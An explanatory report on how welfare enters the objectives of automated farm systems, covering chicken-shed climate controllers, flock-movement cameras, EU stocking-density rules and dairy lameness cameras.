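# How farm, pest control and wildlife automation weighs animal welfare against human goals

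## What it means for a machine to weigh an animal's welfare

Machines now make many of the routine decisions that affect animals on farms and in the wild. Software controls the fans in chicken sheds, collars steer cattle with sound and electric pulses, lasers shoot lice off farmed salmon, and a device in Australia recognises feral cats and poisons them. On farms, this is called precision livestock farming, the use of sensors, cameras and software to monitor and manage animals continuously and automatically.

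Each of these machines serves a human goal, such as cheap chicken or the survival of native wildlife, and each affects how well some animals' lives go. Often the goal and the animals' interests agree. Where they conflict, the machine's design determines how much of the goal is given up for the animals' sake, even if its designers never considered the question.

### What counts as a good life for an animal

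Animal welfare is how well an animal's life is going for it, judged by its health, its feelings and its freedom to behave as its kind does. This definition combines three concerns. *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) identified them in public debate about animals. Farmers and vets tend to stress that an animal should be healthy, grow normally and function well. Other people care most that it is free from long or intense fear and pain and can enjoy ordinary pleasures. Still others want it to live naturally, using the abilities its species evolved.

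Concerns about an animal's health, feelings and natural living overlap, since a sick animal usually feels bad, but they diverge often enough to matter. A calf that drinks from a bucket may get plenty of milk and still have a strong, frustrated urge to suck. A pig that breathes polluted air may develop lung damage without appearing to mind. *Understanding animal welfare* (Fraser, 2008) describes how the psychologist Harry Harlow, who wanted a disease-free colony of monkeys, raised infants in separate cages from a few hours after birth. They grew up in excellent physical health, but they stared into space, circled their cages and rocked for long periods with their heads in their hands. Pursuing naturalness alone can also harm animals, since newborn piglets can die at high rates in outdoor units.

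Scientists who agree on the facts can still reach different conclusions about an animal's welfare. In 1997 a scientific committee of the European Union reviewed the evidence on gestation stalls, in which a pregnant sow cannot walk about or socialise, and found serious welfare problems even in the best stalls. Australian scientists soon reviewed much the same literature and concluded that stalls could meet a pig's welfare requirements. Fraser attributes the disagreement to values, so more experiments on sows would not have settled it. The Australians relied on injuries, growth, immunity and other signs of how well the pigs' bodies functioned, while the Europeans also counted fear, frustration and the chance to root in soft ground.

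A designer who tells a controller to minimise deaths and lost weight has taken the Australian side, quite possibly without knowing about the disagreement. In *The shape of welfare*, Werkheiser describes an automated farm system that reads stress signals from chickens and corrects their heat, light and feed. The system would doubtless reduce their stress, but it would do so by making their surroundings more artificial and less suited to natural chicken behaviour.

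Competing views of animal welfare have moved somewhat closer. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* (2025) describes a now widely accepted view that feelings are part of biological function and that natural living is a benchmark for judging what confinement takes away. The literature that Weary and Robbins (2019) survey in *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* leaves open whether a natural life is good in itself or only because it brings health and pleasure. Dawkins (2021), in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, offers a shorter definition, partly because a programmer could use it. It says that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. By this definition, good welfare does not require natural behaviour that no animal wants to perform, such as fleeing a predator.

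### Feelings, and the measurements that stand in for them

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, note that some writers use the word more broadly, to mean the capacity for any subjective experience, but most arguments about law and welfare concern the narrower sense. Whether an animal is sentient in this narrower sense affects whether a designer has reason to consider it.

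There is a scientific consensus that mammals and birds are conscious. Fish are more disputed. When experimenters injected rainbow trout with acetic acid, the fish rubbed their lips on the tank, breathed faster and ate less, and morphine greatly reduced these effects. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks inside their shells are less likely to leave a good shell than a poor one, which looks more like a trade-off than a reflex. The evidence on insects is mixed. Severely injured insects have carried on feeding and mating, but bees respond more "pessimistically" to ambiguous signals after being shaken. Sceptics reply that fish and invertebrates lack a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely tied to conscious experience in humans. Their opponents answer that a different kind of brain might do the same job, but Browning and Birch point out that those who argue this still need to explain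 which brains are good candidates.

Browning and Birch think lawmakers need not wait to find out whether crabs and prawns can feel, because wrongly treating them as unfeeling may cause immense suffering to billions of animals, a far bigger mistake than imposing needless rules on some businesses. This seems a good reason for a machine to give some weight to any animal that might be able to feel, but it doesn't determine how much.

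Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so people rely on proxies, measurable signs that stand in for them, as walking speed stands in for pain. *Optimising the selection of welfare indicators in farm animals* (2025) describes how inspectors used to check mainly what the farmer provided, such as the size of a pen, and now look more at the animals themselves, for instance at how many are lame. Both approaches measure experience only indirectly. A direct measure of an animal's mental state would be the gold standard, but according to *How do we measure welfare on farm* (2026), a review in the journal *Animal*, it may never be more than hypothetical. Proxies are therefore hard to check, because people would normally validate an indicator by comparing it with what it indicates, and *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* (Browning, 2023) explains that subjective welfare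 does not allow this.

Some plausible measures of welfare track excitement of any kind, pleasant or unpleasant. Dawkins cites a study in which cows' eye temperature fell when handlers confined them for hoof trimming, but also when they got especially tasty food. Levels of the so-called stress hormones rise both in frightened animals and in animals that have found a mate. Dawkins proposes first finding out what animals want, by letting them choose or making them work for it, and only then recording how they look and sound when they have it. Dairy cows, for example, will push open a heavy gate to reach a rotating brush. Chicks' calls do well on this test, since chicks twitter softly when they are warm and in company and give loud, high calls when they are cold or alone.

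A proxy for welfare can also become less reliable when people optimize for it. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, argue that welfare scientists settled early on stress markers because these looked objective. Funding, regulation and consumer pressure then rewarded lower readings, and for years researchers neglected the question of whether animals ever enjoyed themselves. Automation could make this worse, since a controller optimizes its measure continuously. Software designed only to reduce distress calls would score just as well if chicks were too weak to call.

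Browning and Veit recommend using a few different proxies at once, which seems right but raises the question of how to combine them. Foris, Sheng and colleagues (2025) write in *AI for One Welfare* that how to weigh severity against duration is unresolved, and that current assessment protocols contain no validated indicators of feelings. *Advancing the quantitative characterization of farm animal welfare*, which scored 74 British pig systems, says that any way of adding up the parts of welfare will be partly subjective. Werkheiser would leave the parts separate and print them on food packaging as a chart with one axis for each. That may work for a label, but a controller has to set a fan to one speed, and separate scores don't determine which speed to choose.

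### Five places for welfare in a machine

A system's objective is the quantity its designers built it to raise or lower, such as running cost or litres of milk. Welfare can enter as a weighted term in that objective, as a hard limit on what the system may do, as an alarm threshold left to the operator, or as a by-product of some production measure. It can also be left out entirely.

The weighted term and the hard limit fit into one line:

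minimise cost + *w* × harm, subject to harm ≤ *L*

The welfare weight *w* is how much of the human goal the system will give up to avoid one unit of harm to an animal. The hard limit *L* is a condition the system may not break, whatever the gain.

On a hot day, a ventilation controller in a chicken shed might choose between two fan settings. In this invented example, running the fans gently costs 10 and leaves the birds with 6 hours of heat stress, while running them hard costs 14 and leaves 1 hour. The controller multiplies the hours of heat stress by a weight, adds the cost, and picks the setting with the smaller total.

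| Welfare weight *w* (per hour) | Gentle: 10 + 6*w* | Hard: 14 + 1*w* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | gentle |
| 0.5 | 13 | 14.5 | gentle |
| 0.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 | tie |
| 1 | 16 | 15 | hard |

Running the fans hard costs 4 more than the gentle setting and spares the birds 5 hours, so the controller runs them hard when *w*, the weight it gives each hour, is above 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If there is also a limit of 3 hours, the gentle setting exceeds it, and the controller must run the fans hard whatever *w* is.

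A weight and a limit behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the price of electricity doubles, so that the settings cost 20 and 28. The controller now chooses the more expensive setting only if the weight is above 1.6. A controller with a weight of 1, which protected the birds at the old price, now leaves them in the heat for 6 hours, even though nobody has changed the weight. A 3-hour limit would still keep their time in the heat to 3 hours or less.

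*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against using weights for requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable. The paper is about training neural networks, but the reasoning also applies to animal welfare. A weight sets the rate at which harm is traded against other goals, but not how much harm results. Its meaning depends on the units of everything else in the sum, and finding one that gives the desired result takes trial and error. In the paper's example, finding a weight that thinned out a network to a target level took seven full training runs. An engineer can also pass off lowering a weight as routine tuning, whereas anyone can see and contest a limit being raised from 3 hours to 5.

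Some compromises can't be reached with any weight. For example, a third setting, medium, might cost 13 and leave 3 hours of heat stress. Moving from gentle to medium then avoids 3 hours of heat stress at a cost of 1 per hour, and moving from medium to hard avoids 2 more at 0.5 per hour. Any weight high enough to justify the first step also justifies the second, so raising the weight switches the controller from gentle to hard without ever selecting medium. If the controller instead uses no weight and picks the lowest-cost setting that leaves at most 3 hours of heat stress, it chooses medium.

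Limits also have faults. If *w* is zero, nothing in the controller's objective favors going below 3 hours, even when another hour of relief would cost almost nothing. On a very hot day there may be no setting that satisfies the limit, so the designer has to decide in advance what the controller should do then. Ramirez and colleagues accept that weights suit softer preferences, and a designer can use both weights and limits.

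The formula also assumes that harm can be multiplied. Hours are easy to count, but the sixth hour of heat may be far worse than the first. A hard limit requires only a ranking, so that the controller can tell whether a state is worse than the permitted one. A weight also requires the controller to compare the sizes of different improvements. *The Measurability of subjective animal welfare* (Browning, 2022) argues that welfare can in principle be measured on a scale that supports such comparisons. If this is wrong, hard limits would still be usable, but welfare weights would be difficult to justify.

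An alarm threshold is the level of a measured signal at which a system warns a person or acts. If it only warns, the harm can continue until somebody comes. The operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the system after its maker has sold it, often decides how sensitive the alarm should be, which is also a decision about welfare. Suppose a check on an animal costs 2 and a missed illness means 20 hours of pain that the check would have prevented. An operator who wants an alarm only when illness is at least 50% likely is paying 2 to avert an expected 10 hours of pain at that threshold, and so acts as if avoiding an hour of pain were worth 0.2. Setting the threshold at 10% raises that value to 1. Foris and colleagues warn that such thresholds are hard to set and that systems may miss real problems when thresholds are set to keep the number of alarms manageable. Owners who trust the alarm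 may also look at their animals less.

Welfare is a by-product when the system tracks only production and the animals benefit because their suffering happens to cost the farmer money. If every hour of heat stress costs the farmer 0.5 in lost growth, a controller that minimises total cost behaves as if it had a welfare weight of 0.5. In the example, that weight is too low for the controller to turn the fans up. The benefit to animals can still be large. Dawkins notes that a farm with ten chicken houses may produce 3 million birds a year, so cutting deaths by even one percentage point could matter greatly to its finances. It would also spare 30,000 birds a year.

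Improving animals' welfare can also raise their output, but only up to a point. Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal welfare economics*, imagine a farmer deciding how many hens to put in a barn. If the hens are too tightly packed to turn around, a little more space makes them both happier and more productive. The New Zealand economics consultancy NZIER draws the relation as a curve on which worsening conditions reduce output only once they are already very bad. Before that point, animals can lose a good deal of welfare without the farmer losing anything, and a system that monitors only output will not detect the loss. Most of the welfare that suppliers provide may be a by-product of production. *Estimation of the value the public places on regulations*, a study of rules for broiler chickens, describes few suppliers as providing it in any other way.

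### The price that every choice implies

A system whose objective omits animal welfare gives it no weight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the general problem with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that covers one aspect of the world implicitly assigns no value to the rest, so the system may do serious damage for a tiny gain. The designer wanted the robot to move the box subject to common sense, but specified only moving the box.

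A controller that gives no weight to animal welfare still implies an exchange rate between welfare and its other goals. For example, a ventilation controller with no welfare term might run the fans gently, saving 4 units but leaving the birds with 5 more hours of heat stress. This choice implies that an hour of relief is worth at most 0.8 units. If the controller would make the same choice to save a hundredth of a unit, the implied value is close to zero. The designer may never have had such a value in mind, and might be appalled to see it written down, but the controller still treats the birds according to it.

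If a machine's design will imply some value for an animal's welfare anyway, people can at least try to choose that value deliberately. Economists have surveyed the public to estimate it. The *Farmers Weekly* article *Shoppers would pay more for higher-welfare meat, study finds* reports that a University of Reading team, in research for the British government, estimated that people would value a fall in lameness among dairy cows from 30% to 5% at 11p per litre of milk. Sentient Media reports that the government has already used the method to assess policies, though some critics doubt that surveys can predict economic benefits accurately. A deeper worry is that such figures measure how much a cow's pain matters to people, which may be far from how much it matters to the cow. A machine's maker, its operator, the buyer of what it helps to produce, or a regulator may set the value it uses.

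## Climate controllers and cameras in chicken sheds

Most controllers in real chicken sheds are simpler than the invented one that traded cost against hours of heat stress. They hold the air at a target, and whoever chose the target made the trade-off. Very many animals live under such controllers. Animal Law Europe's *A Lifetime of Suffering* puts the number of chickens killed for meat in the EU at no less than six billion a year, most of them five to six weeks old and weighing about 2.5 kg. Farmers call these birds broilers to distinguish them from laying hens.

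### How an automated shed runs

A shed may hold more than 20,000 broilers on a floor covered with litter, such as wood shavings or chopped straw. Before a flock arrives, the farmer programs the controller with a target temperature, a minimum ventilation rate and the hours of light for each day of the birds' lives. Newly hatched chicks cannot keep themselves warm, so the target starts at 30 °C or more. It falls to around 20 °C over the next few weeks, as the birds grow feathers and give off more heat.

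Sensors measure temperature, humidity and, in better-equipped sheds, carbon dioxide and ammonia, a gas that rises from the droppings and irritates eyes and lungs. The controller compares the readings with the schedule. If the shed is too cold, it turns on the heaters and cuts the fans back to the minimum needed to clear moisture and stale air. If the shed is too warm, it starts more fans, and on hot days it may wet the incoming air to cool it. Motors refill the feed lines, meters log how much the birds drink, timers switch the lights, and scales on the floor weigh any bird that steps on them.

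The farmer judges the result mainly by how fast the birds gain weight, how many die, and the feed conversion ratio, which is the kilograms of feed a flock eats per kilogram it gains. At a ratio of 1.7, a 2.5 kg bird has eaten about 4.25 kg of feed. A bird that dies in its fifth week has already eaten most of that, so deaths also worsen the ratio if the farm counts only the weight it sells.

The climate controller's own objective is narrower than any of these measures:

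minimise | measured temperature − target for the flock's age |

The birds' interests enter a climate controller's calculations only through its target. Dawkins and Rowe (2020), in *Poultry welfare monitoring*, trace the usual targets to guidelines from the breeding companies that supply farmers' strains of chicken. *Comparative Evaluation of Hanging Objects as Environmental Enrichment Tools on Broiler Behavior* reports that intensive farms regulate temperature and ventilation to maximise growth. As a by-product, a growth target spares the birds a good deal of misery, because chilled chicks and overheated chickens grow badly.

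The controller's target also suits an average bird. Dawkins notes in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* that poultry farmers set feed, light, medication and drinker height for the whole flock. When the sensor reads 21 °C, 19,000 birds may be comfortable while another 1,000 are in a hot corner of the shed.

Experimental systems for egg farms forecast egg yield and feed use up to ten days ahead, then combine the forecasts with weather data to recommend changes to the shed's climate. They also send alerts when something looks abnormal, but egg yield and feed use are both measures of production. In broiler sheds, newer monitoring systems mostly give farmers information and leave them to act on it, though future systems may do more on their own (University of Tennessee Institute of Agriculture, 2024).

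### What a camera can detect in a crowd

Someone who spends half an hour walking through a shed of 20,000 birds has less than a tenth of a second to look at each one. A camera can record all day, but individual white chickens are hard to tell apart in the footage. The most developed method therefore measures the movement of the whole flock rather than of individual birds.

The technique, optical flow, divides each video frame into small patches and uses changes in each patch's brightness from one frame to the next to estimate the speed and direction of movement there. It then summarises the speeds across the picture with four statistics: the mean, the variance, the skew (how lopsided the spread of speeds is) and the kurtosis (how much of the spread comes from extreme values).

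Skew and kurtosis matter because a lame flock can have the same mean speed as a healthy one. Suppose that in one shed all ten patches of the picture move at a speed of about 3, while in another nine patches move at 1 and the tenth at 21. The mean is about 3 in both, but the skew is far higher in the second shed, where most birds are hardly moving and a few are walking briskly, as one would expect if many had bad legs.

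Commercial flocks fit this pattern, though loosely. *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare*, a review of shed technology, reports that skew has a correlation of 0.42 with mortality, 0.42 with poor walking and 0.57 with hock burn. Hock burns are leg sores that birds develop when they sit for long periods on wet, dirty litter. Squaring these correlations shows that skew accounts for about 18% of the variation between flocks in mortality and 32% of the variation in hock burn. That is enough to pick out sheds that deserve a visit, but far from enough to measure any one bird's pain.

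In *Optical flow, behaviour and broiler chicken welfare in the UK and Switzerland*, movement patterns correlated with deaths and hock burn in both countries, and differences between flocks appeared within the first few days of life. *Recording behaviour of indoor-housed farm animals automatically using machine vision technology* reports that changes in optical flow have also preceded a diagnosis of *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning in people. In *Groups and Individuals*, Gebhardt-Henrich, Stratmann and Dawkins (2021) tested samples of birds one at a time and found that the flock's pattern reflected how individuals behaved.

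Dawkins (2024), in *Active walking in broiler chickens*, recommends sustained walking without defects as the first pattern for cameras to detect, because everyone agrees that it indicates health and existing cameras can recognise it. This seems a sensible proxy for welfare, although a chicken can walk well and still be bored or frightened. Tracking each bird's gait would give a farmer more information, and would be most useful in crowded sheds. However, *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* explains that birds in dense flocks block one another from view, and that software that works on one farm may fail under another farm's lighting, litter or camera angle.

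### Forecasting deaths from the first three days

Dawkins, Ellwood and colleagues (2025), in *The benefits of smart farming*, tested whether cameras add anything to the records farmers already keep. According to Faunalytics' summary of the research, *How Smart Camera Technology Can Benefit Chickens And Farmers*, they collected data between December 2020 and August 2024 on two commercial farms with four barns each. The European farm supplied 40 flocks averaging 23,170 birds. The American farm supplied 48 flocks averaging 18,800 birds, but the team could use only 34 of those flocks because some records were incomplete.

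The OpticFlock camera system filmed the birds between the feed and water lines and summarized their movements from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. as one daily value for each statistic. The team then tried to predict each flock's outcome from the first 15 days of farm records (feed, water, weight and deaths), camera data, or both.

| | European farm | American farm |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 3.99% by day 42 | 9.56% by day 52 |
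| Feed conversion ratio | 1.68 | 1.91 |
| Hock burn | 1.63% | no data |
| Foot sores | 2.63% | no data |

From day two onwards, combining the two sources improved predictions of every outcome on both farms. The camera was most useful at the start, when water meters either missed the chicks' tiny sips or recorded staff flushing the pipes. Data from the first three days of life gave a forecast of how many of the flock would eventually die.

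This lead time is impressive, but the study can't show that warnings prevent deaths, because the team didn't randomly assign flocks to have warnings or go without. The system also can't distinguish problems in the shed from weakness in chicks when they arrive from the hatchery, which the farmer may be able to do little about. Two farms are also a narrow base, however many flocks they raised. McDonald's co-sponsored the grant, and the lead researcher sits on the company's advisory council on chicken sustainability. According to the University of Oxford's *Smart farming & artificial intelligence*, OpticFlock's developers also received $271,865 to extend its testing under FFAR's *SMART Broiler*, a $4 million American programme for objective measures of broiler welfare.

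There is some evidence that early warnings can help. In two chicken houses in northern Italy, air sensors detected a gut disease up to four days before birds looked ill, and early treatment reduced deaths.

Many farmers worry that measures to make chickens more active, such as adding perches or things to peck at, will waste feed, which may make them less willing to act on what cameras show. In the two-farm study, how much the chicks moved in their first 15 days had no relation to feed conversion. Donnelly, Ellwood and colleagues (2026), in *Increased activity in broiler chickens is associated with better feed conversion*, then followed 34 commercial flocks for their whole lives. On average, the more active flocks needed slightly less feed per kilogram, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). Skew had a much clearer link, with a correlation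 of 0.61 with the feed conversion ratio, so flocks in which few birds moved tended to use feed less efficiently.

Deaths may explain much of this. Feed conversion and mortality had a correlation of 0.70, and a sick flock would move less, lose more birds and waste more feed. The finding removes one common reason for not trying to get healthy birds to walk more, but it doesn't show that doing so will save a farmer money.

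### Listening to chicks and hens

Sound may be a better guide than movement to how birds feel, since chicks give distinct calls when they are cold or alone. Researchers at Newcastle University recorded chicks' calls in their first few days. Lucy Asher, who led the project, says in Vet Candy's *Simple way of 'listening' to chicks could dramatically improve welfare* that the calls seemed to predict weight gain and deaths in the whole flock for the rest of its life. She stresses the timing because most measures of chicken welfare come too late in a bird's life to allow major improvements.

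Laying hens are harder to monitor by sound, since adult birds have a wider range of calls and many go outdoors. FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026) describes a two-year British trial by the egg company Noble Foods and the technology firms AgriSound and Aviasenze, with public money from Innovate UK. The companies have placed microphones on a free-range farm in East Yorkshire and in one of Noble's barn units to see whether the same software works in both. The software looks for patterns in the hens' calls and activity that might precede disease, changes in behaviour or poor air quality.

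The partners have nicknamed the device the "Happy-o-Meter", which is premature, because in August 2026 they were still trying to establish whether it gives reliable information. Even a strong link between a sound and later deaths would only show that the device can predict deaths. To show that it measures happiness, they would need to know which sounds hens make when they have what they want.

### How better air earns permission to crowd

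European law ties the number of birds allowed in a shed to the quality of its climate. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) caps the total live weight of chickens at 33 kg per square metre of floor at any time. National governments may raise the cap to 39 kg, and then to 42 kg, for farmers who meet further conditions. For birds of 2.5 kg, the three caps allow 13.2, 15.6 and 16.8 birds per square metre.

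| Cap (kg/m²) | Birds per m² | Floor per bird | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 13.2 | 758 cm² | none |
| 39 | 15.6 | 641 cm² | limits on gas, heat and humidity; documented ventilation, alarms and backups |
| 42 | 16.8 | 595 cm² | also a clean inspection record, good-practice guides and low mortality |

At the highest density, each bird has slightly less space than a sheet of A4 paper (624 cm²). A shed with 1,500 square metres of floor could hold 19,800 birds at the lowest cap and 25,200 at the highest, or 27% more.

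Most of the conditions for stocking chickens at 39 kg per square metre are limits that a climate controller must maintain. At the height of the birds' heads, ammonia must not exceed 20 parts per million and carbon dioxide must not exceed 3,000. When it is colder than 10 °C outside, indoor humidity must average no more than 70% over 48 hours. When it is hotter than 30 °C outside, the shed may be at most 3 °C hotter than the outdoor air. These are all hard limits, but the last depends on the outdoor temperature, so it allows 41 °C indoors on a 38 °C day. Protection from overheating then depends on a vaguer rule that ventilation must be sufficient to prevent it.

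A controller helps a farmer meet the limits because it can match the airflow to the flock. In a steady state, the gas that builds up in a shed follows a simple relation:

concentration indoors − concentration outdoors = gas given off per hour ÷ air replaced per hour

If 27% more birds breathe out 27% more carbon dioxide, the fans must replace 27% more air to keep the concentration the same. A farmer needs powerful, well-controlled fans to do this on a cold night without chilling the birds, and one who has them may then apply to keep more chickens.

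To go from 39 to 42 kg, a farmer also needs at least seven consecutive flocks with mortality below a line that rises with age:

mortality limit = 1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days

For birds slaughtered at 42 days, the mortality limit is 3.52%. The European farm in the camera study lost 3.99% by that age, so its average flock would have exceeded the limit. In a flock of 23,170, about 924 birds died, and deaths would have to stay below about 816 to meet the limit. If cameras and better ventilation saved about 110 of those birds, the shed already held 39 kg of birds per square metre, and the farmer met the other conditions, the farmer could add almost 1,800 birds. At the new death rate, about 880 birds in the larger flock would die, still fewer than before, but each of the nearly 25,000 birds would have 7% less floor space.

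Whether this trade-off is good for the chickens depends on how much space matters to them compared with air and health. The Council of the European Union had a scientific reason to link stocking density to indoor climate, because an expert committee had concluded that a good climate reduces the harm from crowding. But climate control doesn't remove that harm entirely, give birds more room to walk, or slow the rapid growth that the same committee criticised. The limits also apply only to farms that want the higher densities. A farm at 33 kg per square metre has no numerical limit on ammonia, so its birds may have more room but worse air.

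The 2007 caps on stocking density for meat chickens still apply. In July 2026 the EU adopted its first livestock strategy, which covers welfare and competitiveness, according to The Poultry Site's *EU adopts first-ever livestock strategy to boost sector resilience* (2026). Proposals on hens and broilers are expected by the end of the year, according to Goodlede's *EU Cage-Free Farming Legislation Moves Closer to Reality*. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would give egg producers 12 years to abandon cages and end the routine killing of male chicks. The article mentions no new density limit for meat chickens. The Commission is due to present the text on 9 December.

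### Does the technology deliver for the birds?

In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, Dawkins, who helped to develop OpticFlock, says the answer depends on whether the people involved agree on a definition of welfare that includes the animals' point of view, whether computers can recognise welfare and the systems then give it high priority, and whether welfare improves on real farms.

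In chicken sheds, automation has so far improved mostly at recognising welfare problems. Cameras can detect some signs of ill health at the level of the flock, and microphones may come to detect distress. But putting a camera next to an ordinary climate controller does not make the controller give welfare more priority, though the farmer may do so after reading an alert. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) found little hard evidence of any large benefit to animals on real farms, although the systems that farmers buy have shown benefits for production and working hours. On Italian farms, for instance, automatic detection of cows ready to breed was common (48.6%), while automatic detection of lameness was very rare (0.2%).

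Their twelve threats begin with direct harm from the machines. Equipment can break down, which is especially dangerous in a closed shed where thousands of birds depend on the fans. Devices can also hurt the animals that wear them. Engineers redesigned a tracking harness for chickens after it caused injuries, and the new version became infested with blood-sucking mites. Ceiling cameras avoid this problem but are more exposed to the next threat, poor validation, in which software that did well on its training data fails on a new farm. Only 14% of the systems on sale for monitoring dairy cows' welfare had been through an external trial.

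The fourth threat is that systems measure what is easy to measure. Tuyttens and colleagues warn that software may treat the average as good and raise an alarm only for departures from it. Donnelly and colleagues scored each flock's activity by its distance from the median flock, which is reasonable for comparing flocks but less so for triggering alarms. If most fast-growing chickens walk badly by their fifth week, a flock that walks equally badly would look normal and trigger no warning.

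Other threats come from how people respond to the technology. Farmers may trust the system too much or too little, spend less time with their animals and become less able to tell how they are doing. They may redesign buildings to suit the sensors, and farms may become more industrial. The technology may also lower the moral status of animals in society, leading people to see them even more as tools, give their interests even less weight and eat more of them. These effects are the hardest to predict, and Tuyttens and colleagues present them as possibilities without estimating how likely they are.

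### Entrenchment or earlier care

Some animal advocates think the larger danger is that the technology will succeed. Tucker-Davis argues in *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) is a Strategic Mistake* (2025) that lower mortality, lower labour costs and better feed conversion make intensive farming more profitable and so harder to replace. When antibiotics prevented disease in crowded conditions, farmers crowded animals more. Large companies can best afford the new systems, and regulators who can't evaluate the software may come to depend on the industry's figures. Payne reports in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (2026) that critics have a similar worry about devices that detect pain, which they think may do more to strengthen factory farming than to improve it.

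The directive provides a mechanism for this argument, since it lets farms with lower mortality keep more birds in each shed. But fuller sheds don't by themselves mean more chickens in total. If people buy the same amount of meat, farms need fewer sheds, and lower mortality means fewer chicks have to hatch. Sending a million birds to slaughter takes about 1,106,000 chicks at the American farm's mortality of 9.56%, and about 1,042,000 at 4%.

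Total suffering rises only if lower costs reduce prices and people buy enough extra chicken to outweigh the fall in suffering per bird. Tucker-Davis thinks an increase is likely, but doesn't estimate how large it would be. If sales rose by 5%, suffering per bird would have to fall by roughly 5% to leave the total unchanged, which early treatment of disease might achieve. Early treatment would be much less likely to offset a 30% rise. Another claim is that profitable farms delay the arrival of alternatives to meat in the longer term. This effect could outweigh everything else, but nobody seems able to measure it.

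In a reply to Tucker-Davis, Thom Norman argues that the technology is probably coming whatever advocates do, so they should try to build welfare into it before its design is settled. Norman suggests that some groups could oppose it while others work with developers. Tucker-Davis accepts that ignoring it would be a mistake but wants advocates to work with regulators rather than the industry, and to press for restrictions such as a ban on fully automated farms without people on site.

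The two positions are closer on the law than they look. Legislators could apply the limits on ammonia, heat and mortality to every shed and stop offering higher stocking density as a reward. Farmers would still have a reason to buy good controllers, and the birds would keep the benefit. Without such a change, farmers will probably use part of any improvement to keep more birds, because the rules reward better conditions with permission to do so.

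The case for better evidence of harm is strongest at the slaughterhouse, where the directive already has vets look for sores and disease that suggest bad conditions on the farm. *Validation of an automated system for at-slaughter assessment of footpad dermatitis* describes cameras that photograph feet and hocks on lines in France and Poland running at 12,000 and 15,000 birds an hour. At the higher speed, more than four birds pass every second, too fast for a person to examine each one. A camera can record them all, including the lame birds that a flock average hides, although by then it is too late to help them. The images in that validation did not identify the birds' flocks. For enforcement, inspectors would need to trace each image to a shed and get access to the data, which farms and processors may have good commercial reasons to withhold.

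## Lameness cameras and milking robots on dairy farms

A lame cow is usually in pain and costs her owner money. UKRI's *Hoofcount Vision Detection for Early Signs of Digital Dermatitis Lesions and Lameness*, a project page from Britain's public research funder, says that around 30% of the country's dairy cows have some lameness at any one time. It also says that each case costs the farmer around £300, because lameness affects milk yield, fertility and how long a cow stays in the herd. Even a farmer who didn't care how cows feel would therefore want to find the lame ones early. But farmers tend to underestimate how many of their cows are lame, and those with large herds have little time to watch each animal walk.

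### How a camera scores a cow's walk

CattleEye, a company in Belfast, sells a system that needs only an ordinary security camera above the passage where cows leave the milking parlour. Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) describe in *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* how the software finds a cow's outline in at least 40 frames shot over two seconds and identifies her by her coat pattern and the shape of her head. It then marks fixed points on her body and tracks them from frame to frame. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, turns these movements into a score from 0 (walks well) to 100 (very likely lame). Each 25 points correspond to one grade on the 0 to 3 scale that British assessors use, and a score of 50 or more counts as lame.

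The camera can score a cow after every milking, up to 21 times a week, and the software also uses her past footage. It may therefore detect a change in a cow that would look normal to a visiting vet. Outsiders can't check exactly how it does this, because CattleEye has not disclosed its reference points or its network (Szyc, Hebda and colleagues, 2025, *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows*).

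### How well cameras and vets agree

Researchers usually test these systems against human scorers, who often disagree with one another. *Video-based Automatic Lameness Detection of Dairy Cows using Pose Estimation* (2024) notes that a classifier can only be as good as the human scores it relies on, and that studies seldom report how reliable those scores are.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues had a vet score three herds about once a week and compared 6,040 of these scores with CattleEye's weekly averages. The two agreed on whether a cow was lame 87% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the cows were sound. Two scorers who each picked one cow in eight at random and called her lame would agree about 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

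kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.4

When a second vet scored some of the same cows, the two vets' scores had a kappa of only 0.41, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The second vet and the camera each identified about half of the cows that the first vet called lame.

A better test is whether the score predicts what a foot trimmer finds under the hoof. The camera did better than the vet at this in the first study, but only 84 cows had their feet checked. *Evaluation of a fully automated video surveillance system for cattle lameness detection*, by Siachos, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, and the vet did better.

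| | Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | Siachos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Farms | 3 | 8 |
| Paired walking scores | 6,040 | 27,082 |
| Agreement with vets | 87% | 81.5–86.3% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.23–0.41 |
| Cows with painful lesions that the camera flagged | 52% | 40% |
| Cows with painful lesions that the vet flagged | 29% | 53% |

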